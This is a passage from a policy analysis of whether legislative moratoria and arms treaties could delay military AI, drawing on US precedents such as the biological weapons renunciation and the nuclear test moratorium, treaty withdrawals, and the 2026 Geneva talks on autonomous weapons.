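Posner and Vermeule think the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors has no good justification. Legislatures already constrain their successors by borrowing money, creating pension rights and signing contracts, and they see no reason to treat an entrenched statute as worse. On their view, Congress could pass a ten-year delay that only a two-thirds vote could repeal, unless some other part of the Constitution forbade it. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and other critics argued that the Constitution's original meaning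 rules entrenchment out. Entrenchment lets people rely on the law but frustrates democratic majorities, a trade-off Gilbert (2019) describes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*. It would not necessarily favour caution, since a Congress keen on military AI could entrench a duty to deploy it.

A legislature that cannot stop its successors from reversing a policy may still be able to make them pay compensation for doing so. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court considered savings banks that had taken over failing rivals because regulators promised them favourable accounting rules. Congress later abolished the rules. The Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts but did not restore the rules. A ministry could similarly promise to compensate companies that invested in testing on the understanding that a delay would last.

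Procedural rules offer a softer kind of protection. Examples in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) include compulsory hearings, limits on when members may introduce a bill, and supermajorities at particular stages. In June 2026 Steven Horsford, a Nevada congressman, proposed such a rule for nuclear tests. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require a president to give Congress 180 days' notice and then obtain a law approving the test, with the votes of two-thirds of all senators. Under the amendment, either house would keep its constitutional right to change its rules "at any time". A later Congress could also repeal the whole section by ordinary legislation. The rule would mainly stop a president from acting alone.

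Lawyers also distinguish formal entrenchment, which makes a rule legally hard to change, from functional entrenchment, which works through politics, by leaving fewer powerful people who want to change it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question whether the law should restrict only formal entrenchment. Even constitutions cannot enforce themselves, and Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks how they come to withstand opposition. Part of the answer is that people make plans and build careers around them. The record of American moratoria suggests that such plans and careers matter more than the legal form.

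### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had just succeeded after 25 years of effort.

Nixon's decision followed a review that his defense secretary had requested. Public anger had been growing since 1968, when nerve agent from an Army test site in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep. Nixon's stated reasons included the unpredictability of biological weapons, which is close to a safety argument. He also had a far more reliable deterrent in the country's thousands of nuclear warheads.

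Nixon's 1969 promise to give up biological weapons was legally weak, because it bound only the executive branch and any successor could have restarted the programme. But over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile, and the government turned part of the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research. Defensive research continued, so many of the scientists kept working in their field. The promise gained stronger legal force when the United States joined a treaty banning the weapons in 1975, and again when Congress made it a crime to develop or possess them in 1990.

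The US renunciation of biological weapons has held for 57 years, with one known lapse. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite President Nixon's order and without the White House's knowledge. The Soviet Union did much worse, secretly expanding its own programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. American restraint survived partly because Washington didn't learn the scale of the cheating until around 1990, when it had little interest in germ weapons of its own.

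### Two bans that ended

In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter would launch at a satellite. The Soviet Union had a working anti-satellite weapon but had not tested it in space since June 1982. Congress worried about an arms race in orbit and used the yearly defence acts to restrain President Reagan.

Congress's first attempt to stop anti-satellite tests only postponed them. It banned the tests until 1 March 1985 and then allowed up to three (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Before testing against an object in space, Reagan had to certify that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. He only had to send a certificate to meet this condition, which he did on 20 August (Reagan Library, 1985). On 13 September, an F-15 destroyed an old American research satellite.

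In December 1985 Congress banned further tests against objects in space. It renewed the ban each year on condition that the Soviet Union did not test either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. The Air Force looked for a way around the ban, and a source in the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* said it wanted two or three more tests "to maintain at least some momentum". It flew two in 1986, aiming the missile's sensor at stars. Reagan asked Congress in *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (Reagan, 1987) not to reimpose the moratorium, but the House voted to continue it.

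By 1988 the Pentagon had abandoned the anti-satellite missile, partly because of Congress and partly because of development problems. The House then rejected an indefinite ban by 205 votes to 197, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. So the yearly ban lasted about three years and ended after the missile programme it targeted. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) credits Congress's limits and Moscow's voluntary moratoria with slowing deployment on both sides. American interest continued, and in 2008 the Navy shot down a failing satellite with a missile-defence interceptor.

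A three-year ban on testing against realistic targets seriously set back a missile program that already had technical problems. The same ban would do less to hinder targeting software, because engineers could keep improving it in simulation.

The Spratt-Furse ban of 1993 was a standing law that applied at an earlier stage, research and development. Congress made it American policy not to conduct work at that stage that "could lead to" production of a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's power. The House Armed Services Committee feared that such small warheads would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. It also doubted they would be useful now that conventional bombs could be so accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*.

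The law held for ten years. After the attacks of September 2001, officials in a new administration worried about chemical and biological weapons in deep bunkers and saw a new use for the weapons the law covered. In March 2003 the Pentagon asked for repeal, arguing that the ban had harmed efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction (Kucia, in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*). Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld presented this as a small step: "It is a study. It is nothing more and nothing less." CBS News' *Congress Moves To Lift Nuke Ban* reported that the Senate voted 51 to 43 against an amendment to keep the ban. President Bush signed the repeal in the annual defence act on 24 November.

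Under the research ban, scientists at the weapons laboratories could not be sure which studies "could lead to" a weapon, and officials argued that the law barred them from advancing their work. Opponents of full repeal proposed allowing research while still banning development and deployment, but a senator objected in the Congressional Record (2003) that even this would continue the "chilling effect". Congress settled for a weaker check, requiring the Energy Department to get congressional approval before engineering development. John Spratt, who had co-written the original ban, conceded that the administration had "basically won that argument".

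Repeal did not quickly lead to a new weapon. Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research* reports that the act authorised up to $6 million for studies that might include low-yield warheads. The Navy first deployed a low-yield warhead on its submarine missiles around the end of 2019, by modifying an existing warhead. If a military AI system already existed when a delay ended, there would be no similar lag before a government could use it.

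### The nuclear test moratorium

Since 1963 a treaty has barred the United States from testing nuclear weapons anywhere but underground. The American moratorium on underground tests began with a protest movement in Kazakhstan. The protesters pushed Moscow into closing a test site there and announcing a one-year moratorium in October 1991. American campaigners then pressed Congress to respond in kind (Arms Control Association, 2025). The House passed a one-year pause. In the Senate, sponsors recruited James Exon, a hawkish Nebraska Democrat, by cutting the pause to nine months, though the revised bill also called for an end to all testing after 1996 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). President George H. W. Bush disliked the clause but signed it in October 1992, a month before an election, because it was part of a spending bill that also funded a giant particle collider in Texas, his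 home state.

The law allowed up to 15 tests between the end of the pause and 30 September 1996, mainly to check weapons with new safety features. Clinton used none of them. He extended the pause in July 1993 and warned that he would prepare to test if another country did. China tested that October, and Clinton extended the pause again.

After September 1996, US law forbade American nuclear tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since. So on its plain wording, the prohibition ended more than 28 years ago. Successive presidents have chosen to continue the moratorium, even after the Senate rejected a treaty in 1999 that would have made it binding.

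An earlier pause in nuclear testing had much less to support it. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated, but both resumed in September 1961, two weeks apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* describes them as resuming "with alacrity". Both were still designing new kinds of warhead and could not get the data they needed without test explosions.

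By the 1990s the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. It had carried out 1,054 tests, and Clinton paired the testing moratorium with a programme called stockpile stewardship, which uses computer simulation and "subcritical" experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 such experiments by May 2024. For fiscal year 2026 the nuclear agency requested $4.2 billion for the research that supports this work. The weapons laboratories might have led a campaign to resume testing, but they received large budgets to work without it. Their directors must report every year on whether the weapons still work. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that a return to testing would mostly help Russia and China catch up.

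This is the most useful precedent for military AI. A ministry could give the engineers who want to field a system a well-funded alternative, such as a large programme of simulation and trials, so that they would have something to lose if the delay ended. It could then ask them to certify each year whether the delay is doing any harm.

The moratorium is now under its greatest strain since 1992. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said these would be "systems tests", not nuclear explosions (ExchangeMonitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*). But in February 2026 a senior official ruled out only a return to giant atmospheric explosions and spoke of matching China and Russia (SpaceWar). American officials accuse China of a secret test in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons of TNT.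 China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive (Kimball 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Defense Daily, *State Department Arms Control Chief*).

Supporters of testing see the moratorium as one-sided. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, cites DiNanno's charge that Russia and China have broken their own moratoria. The dispute is partly about what a moratorium forbids. The United States interprets its own as forbidding any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, while other countries may read theirs more loosely. The United States could therefore adopt the looser reading, carry out very small explosions and still claim to observe the moratorium,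 much as Japan's cabinets kept Article 9 while loosening their interpretation of it.

A full-scale test would take longer. The official estimate is 24 to 36 months from a president's order, which means up to October 2028 for Trump's order. Kimball cites an internal planning document from February that gives the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out the directive. The delay gives Congress and other countries time to object. But more of it comes from environmental and safety rules than from equipment, and a president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

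Congress has so far done little to strengthen or end the moratorium on nuclear testing. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Prevent Trump from Restarting Nuclear Testing* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) describes a bill to cut off funding for tests. The Senate Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing in its 2027 defence bill, though some Republican offices had considered language to speed up preparations for very small explosions (Liang, 2026, in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*). The 2026 defence act probably just moved an old clause to another part of the legal code. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the act would end the moratorium, but the wording it quotes matches the exception in the 1992 law.

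No American nuclear explosion had followed by the autumn. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency responsible for the warheads, set off a blast in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to make other countries' small nuclear tests easier to detect (NNSA, 2026).

### The 2022 pledge on satellites

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forced astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter. The following April, the White House promised not to conduct such tests, as Hennigan (2022) reported in *White House Bans U.S. Anti-Satellite Weapons Tests*. More than 30 countries have since made similar pledges, though Russia and China have not.

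This promise is legally the weakest of the five because it rests on a president's word. It covers only destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, air or sea, and the United States had not used one against a satellite since 2008. The country can still build such missiles, fire them past a target and jam satellites with radio signals. No American breach is publicly known. The American armed forces depend on satellites more than any rival's do, so their commanders have reason to want orbits free of debris.

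### What the lasting promises share

| What the United States gave up | Legal form | How long it held | Main substitute | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | President's decision, later a treaty and criminal law | 57 years so far | Nuclear weapons | Rarely |
| Anti-satellite tests, 1985 | Yearly ban | About 3 years | None ready | Yes |
| Research on low-yield nuclear weapons | Standing statute | 10 years | Accurate conventional bombs | Rarely |
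| Nuclear test explosions | Statute, then presidents' choice | 34 years so far | Simulation and subcritical experiments | Yes, unless very small |
| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | President's pledge | Over 4 years so far | Non-destructive tests, jamming | Yes |

Legal strength is a poor guide to how long these promises lasted. The ban on low-yield research was a standing statute and ended after ten years, while the test moratorium has continued for nearly three decades since the legal condition for ending it was met. The moratorium has lasted through six changes of president, and the biological renunciation has lasted through ten. If each new president had been only 80 per cent likely to keep each policy, the moratorium would have had a 26 per cent chance of lasting this long and the renunciation an 11 per cent chance.

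Ease of detection does not distinguish well between the bans that lasted and those that lapsed either. Anyone with good radar could have detected an anti-satellite test in 1986, yet Congress let the ban on those tests lapse. The American renunciation of biological weapons lasted even though a secret germ laboratory is very hard to find. Detection probably matters more for holding rivals to their promises than for holding a government to its own.

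Low military value and good substitutes better explain why some moratoria lasted. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons, and the weapons laboratories can do without nuclear test explosions because they have simulation. But judgements about military value and substitutes can change. In 1993 a committee thought low-yield warheads had little use, but ten years later officials saw a use for them against bunkers, even though accurate conventional bombs were better than ever. The lasting promises also had supporters inside government who benefited from them or at least lost little. The Air Force and the weapons scientists gained nothing from the two bans that ended, and both worked to loosen them.

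Most military AI is more like the cases where bans ended, because the Pentagon values it highly and the obvious substitute, a human analyst or pilot, is slower and more expensive. AI in nuclear command is closer to the cases where bans lasted, since leaders already have a system that works and gain little by automating the final decision.

Five cases can support only rough conclusions. Three of the five promises lasted, which in a random sample would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. These cases are not a random sample, however. People remember the 1969 renunciation because it lasted and the 2003 fight because it was public, while a directive that a department quietly dropped after a year would leave little trace. Adding the failed pause of 1958 would reduce the rate to a half. All the cases are American, and nobody knows how often the United States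 would have tested or built these weapons without a promise.

Safety was also rarely the main motive. Congress wanted to slow arms races and make nuclear war less likely, and only the 2022 pledge was mainly about the physical danger of a test. Several of the promises depended on what rivals did. None held back a weapon until it had passed a safety test, the kind of promise supporters of delaying military AI usually have in mind.

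## Arms treaties and the talks on autonomous weapons

A country that declares a moratorium alone leaves its rivals free to build the weapon. A treaty can restrain them too, and it usually requires members to give notice before withdrawing. Some treaties also let members inspect each other. How much these provisions would help delay military AI depends on what happens when a member no longer wants to comply.

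### How a treaty binds

A government that signs a treaty mostly announces an intention. It takes on the full obligations when it ratifies the treaty, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Until then, it has only a weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A treaty among many countries normally takes effect after a set number have ratified it, which can take years.

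Leaving an arms treaty is easier than joining one. Most nuclear arms treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member judges this for itself, gives its reasons and waits for the notice period to end. In practice, an American president can withdraw without asking the Senate. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before a president gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without that warning, and its lawyers later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

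A treaty delaying military AI would therefore be harder for the United States to adopt than an ordinary law, but easier for a president to end. Congress could make the delay harder to end by also writing it into domestic law, as it did with the ban on biological weapons.

| Treaty | Took effect | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
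| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 | Six months | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | March 1975 | Three months | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 | Six months | The United States left in August 2019 |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | July 1998 | One year | Still in force |
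| Anti-personnel landmine ban | March 1999 | Six months | Five European countries left between December 2025 and February 2026 |
| New START | February 2011 | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |

All seven treaties lasted more than ten years, the length of the delay in the earlier example. That is encouraging, but shorter-lived treaties are easily forgotten. The naval treaty that followed the Washington treaty, for example, took effect in 1937 and lasted only until war broke out in 1939.

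In general, states rarely withdraw from treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral agreements since 1945. If the average agreement had 20 members, about 1.4 per cent of memberships ended that way. But most of these agreements cover matters such as trade, transport or fishing, where a member gives up much less than a weapon. None of the four treaties in the table that limited the main weapons of great powers (Washington, ABM, INF and New START) is still in force.

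In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals by states from international organisations. States were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, and when other members had already left. Nationalism was not the main cause. International organisations provide services that arms treaties do not, so the comparison is loose, but the finding about earlier departures suggests that if one state withdrew from an agreement to delay military AI, others could follow.

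### Two agreements that delayed a weapon

Most arms treaties ban a weapon or limit its numbers, and few suspend one for a fixed time. The closest precedent for delaying military AI is from the Hague peace conference of 1899, where states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued against a permanent ban. He said that nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to aim a bomb, so bystanders would die, but that a better aircraft might one day hit only military targets and shorten wars.

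Crozier's reason for waiting was close to a safety condition, but the agreement set only an expiry date. By the time states met again in 1907, airships had improved, and Germany, France, Russia, Japan and Italy did not sign the renewal. Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. Aircraft had become militarily useful faster than they had become accurate, and the same could happen with an AI targeting system during a ten-year delay.

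The Washington Naval Treaty achieved a much more important pause. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships and battlecruisers for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also scrapped many existing and half-built ships. The treaty capped the American and British battle fleets at 525,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet at 315,000. The 1930 London Naval Treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936.

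The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take several years to build and are hard to hide. Japan and Italy exceeded the agreed size for some cruisers. The larger problem was that the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build cruisers instead of battleships. A pause on autonomous drones might similarly lead armed forces to spend more on AI that selects targets for human pilots.

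The pause ended because different people took charge of the Japanese navy. Many officers resented Japan's lower limit, and in 1933 and 1934 a navy minister who sympathised with them forced out senior admirals who had supported the treaties. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for all five.

The two years' notice gave the others time to react. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. The first entered service about a year before the *Yamato*, the giant battleship that Japan started that November. With software, every member could spend the two years preparing its targeting system and field it the day after the treaty ended. The notice would protect members from surprise, but it would not prolong the delay by much.

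### Withdrawal, cheating and expiry

The ABM Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had not been a missile threat to America when the treaty was signed in 1972. Russia had largely complied, and satellites could monitor most of what mattered. The treaty ended because the United States had come to value missile defences more than the limit on them. The day after it ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

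The INF Treaty had much stronger inspections. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and inspected each other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had ended by then, and Washington relied on intelligence that it could not fully publish. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of missiles in the range the treaty covered. The United States left on 2 August 2019 and tested a formerly banned type of missile 16 days later, using a modified Tomahawk that it already owned.

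The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly violated it through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The convention gave members no right to inspect each other. Staying in let the Soviet Union benefit from other countries' restraint, while withdrawing would have warned them. Statistics on treaty withdrawal do not count secret violations, the kind of failure that hidden software would make easiest.

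New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for that, and said it would still observe the limits. The treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, without either country having to give notice or explain a withdrawal.

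The withdrawals from the landmine ban are the most recent case, and probably the most worrying for a delay to military AI. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland border Russia, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine they concluded that they might need mines to slow an attack. Finland and Poland had joined the ban only in 2012, and in June 2025 the Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 to withdraw. The ban was clear and widely admired, and these democracies have a strong interest in international law, but their voters and legislators hardly objected to leaving it.

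A military AI treaty could copy the landmine ban's rule on withdrawal. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. This stops states from leaving when they are most tempted to. But Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, even though the treaty has no procedure for suspension.

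### Why some bans last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examine attempts to control weapons since antiquity and group the reasons some succeeded into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to bystanders and disruption of political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, comply with it and verify that others do, and on how many countries have to take part.

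The ban on blinding lasers fits this account well. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could blind soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, just after the Pentagon had cancelled a laser rifle programme, states agreed not to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. People saw permanent blindness as an especially cruel injury, and soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy. Armed forces also gave up little, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people.

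States have kept the ban on blinding lasers for 28 years without inspections, and no army has used these weapons on a large scale. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, since armies might have bought few of them anyway. Members are also still allowed to develop and store them. Because the treaty banned the use of a weapon that had not yet spread, it doesn't show that states can hold back a weapon they badly want.

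The other cases support part of the theory. Military value explains most of the withdrawals, since Japan wanted more battleships, Bush wanted missile defences and Finland wanted mines. The number of countries mattered for the INF Treaty, because China was outside it. Verification is a less reliable explanation, since the ABM Treaty was easy to check but ended, while the laser ban is hard to check and has lasted. The landmine ban set an unusually clear line by prohibiting the weapon entirely, but still lost members when the threat grew.

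Battleships are the hardest case for the theory because almost every admiral in 1922 thought they were the most valuable weapon. Governments still paused building them because they could barely afford the ships after the First World War, and each wanted to stop the others at least as much as it wanted ships of its own. Pausing cheap drones would save much less money. A pause on very expensive AI development might appeal to finance ministers more than a pause on fielding finished software.

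By these standards, autonomous weapons are poor candidates for a treaty. Armed forces value them, governments disagree about the definition, and inspectors would struggle to examine the software. Many countries would also have to join. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, points out in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make, so individuals and criminal groups could get them too. AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons is again a better candidate, partly because only nine countries have them.

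### The talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. The members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and adopted the latest one in 2003. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each member a veto.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met since 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Its last mandate, which ended in 2026, was to work out the elements of an "instrument", but left open whether this would be a treaty. The group's chair said that its task was no more and no less than this (UN, 2026).

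ThePrint reported in March that the draft the experts discussed calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. This is a condition of use, so an army that met it could field an autonomous weapon immediately, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to the commander's discretion.

Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Türk would also prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. This second prohibition would work as a conditional delay, because a weapon would become legal once engineers could predict its behaviour well enough. States would still have to agree on what was good enough and who would run the tests.

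Delegates have spent much of their time arguing over single words. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the name of the weapons under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and others replied that the laws of war do not distinguish weapons by whether they kill. If the word stays, a government could claim that the rules don't cover a drone built to wreck vehicles or radar, even if it sometimes kills the crew.

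*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that, by the experts' last session, diplomats doubted the group would agree on anything. The group did adopt a report, but campaigners quoted in The Express Tribune (2026) accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

Supporters of a treaty then tried to show how many countries were behind them. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, called on CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, recorded that a resolution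 on the subject had passed in November 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one called for "an instrument" without specifying a treaty, which made it easier to support.

The CCW's review conference in November was due to consider two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. The United States suggested five years of talks on a non-binding text, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

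### A mandate without a legal form

Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, and much of the work moved into informal meetings. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes how the text changed. Most members at first supported Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, the draft contained alternatives to "negotiate" and to "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still proposed to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words too, and they were gone by half past three.

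The members finally agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The experts' previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they will write the instrument itself. The members will decide in 2028 whether it should be binding, and any member can still block it at the end. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

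Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker claim. Edwards reports the campaign's worldwide total of 130, which covers more than the statements made at this conference. Even if only two-thirds of the 98 were firm supporters, they would be about half of the CCW's members.

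That could be enough for another route to a protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the meeting that, under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members, currently 65, can ask the UN to convene a conference to negotiate one. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus. Opponents could therefore attend and argue that they still had a veto.

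Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as the countries behind the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could write a stricter treaty faster that way, but the United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out. A treaty among states that were not planning to field such weapons soon would directly delay very little. It might still make the weapons harder to sell, or discourage a member's allies from using them on its territory.

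Even if the experts succeeded, a binding protocol would take time to come into force. The laser protocol took effect 33 months after states adopted it, because 20 states had to consent to it and another six months then had to pass. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect around August 2031. Until then, the Geneva decision does not stop anyone from building, testing or using an autonomous weapon.

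The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year because it expects the risks to be "far harder to contain", in the words of its advocacy material, after the weapons spread. The history of the laser ban supports this. There may be little time left, since activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently are already in use in a few places, though not yet widely.

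### What the main military powers want

The United States argues that the existing laws of war govern autonomous weapons, and that voluntary guidelines are the best way to apply them. Those laws require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The argument has some merit, because a new treaty could ban a drone that was more accurate than a frightened soldier. But the laws of war restrict attacks without setting a maximum error rate for targeting models, so relying on them would leave each armed force to decide when a model is ready for service.

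Russia also regards existing law as sufficient and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests, according to Jurist. It has repeatedly resisted efforts to move the subject to the General Assembly, where it has no veto. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) rejected that year's resolution as having "an unacceptable goal". In Geneva, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. This may have been true, or it may have been an excuse to avoid bargaining.

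China has kept more freedom of action. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Four years later a Chinese working paper described an unacceptable weapon as one that, among other features, is fully autonomous throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, and can learn beyond what humans expect. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody could switch off, so a ban limited to weapons with all these features would delay almost nothing. China has also argued that rules should not obstruct peaceful uses of the technology. It was not among the five countries that voted against the October resolution.

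India was not among them either, and had voted for the 2025 resolution. Explaining that vote, India (2025) called the CCW the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Lex International nevertheless counts India among the main opponents of negotiations. Both descriptions can be true because a government can support a resolution while insisting on a forum where it has a veto. According to South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, India also worries that too much attention to AI's dangers could stigmatise technology that developing countries need.

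In the same document, India says it supports the eventual elimination of landmines but abstained on the resolution about the ban because it has long borders to defend. It adds that effective and affordable alternatives would make landmines considerably easier to give up. As with the American moratoria, having a substitute seems to matter more than a legal argument. A country that lacks pilots, or whose enemy jams the radio links to its drones, has no obvious substitute for autonomy.

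Democracies also disagree among themselves about binding rules. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted them. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared ending up with nothing.

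### Pledges outside the treaty system

Governments have agreed more easily on non-binding texts. Under the American Political Declaration of 2023, states should have senior officials review the most consequential military uses of AI, test systems rigorously throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version, from February 2023, also included a call for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out.

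The declaration sets conditions for using military AI but doesn't set a date until which states should wait. Its testing provision could cause a delay, since an army that took the provision seriously would hold back a system until it passed its tests. But each army chooses its own tests and decides when it has tested enough, and other members have no right to see the results.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China refused.

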